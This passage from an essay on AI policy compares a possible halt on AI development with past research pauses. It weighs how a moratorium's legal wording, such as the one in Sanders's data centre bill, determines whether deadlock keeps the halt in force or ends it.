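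By contrast, the pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research ended once there were replacement rules, and the researchers wanted to get back to work. AI companies would push much harder to resume work than virologists did, so a halt might end too early instead, as Belrose feared.

The wording of the law would determine whether supporters or opponents of a halt had to win a vote. The moratorium in Sanders's data centre bill would last until Congress acted to end it, so a deadlock would keep it in force. Legislators could instead make a halt expire every two years unless they renewed it, which would make a permanent ban less likely. But a deadlock would then end the halt even if nobody had solved alignment, and people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would consider that a worse mistake than a permanent ban.
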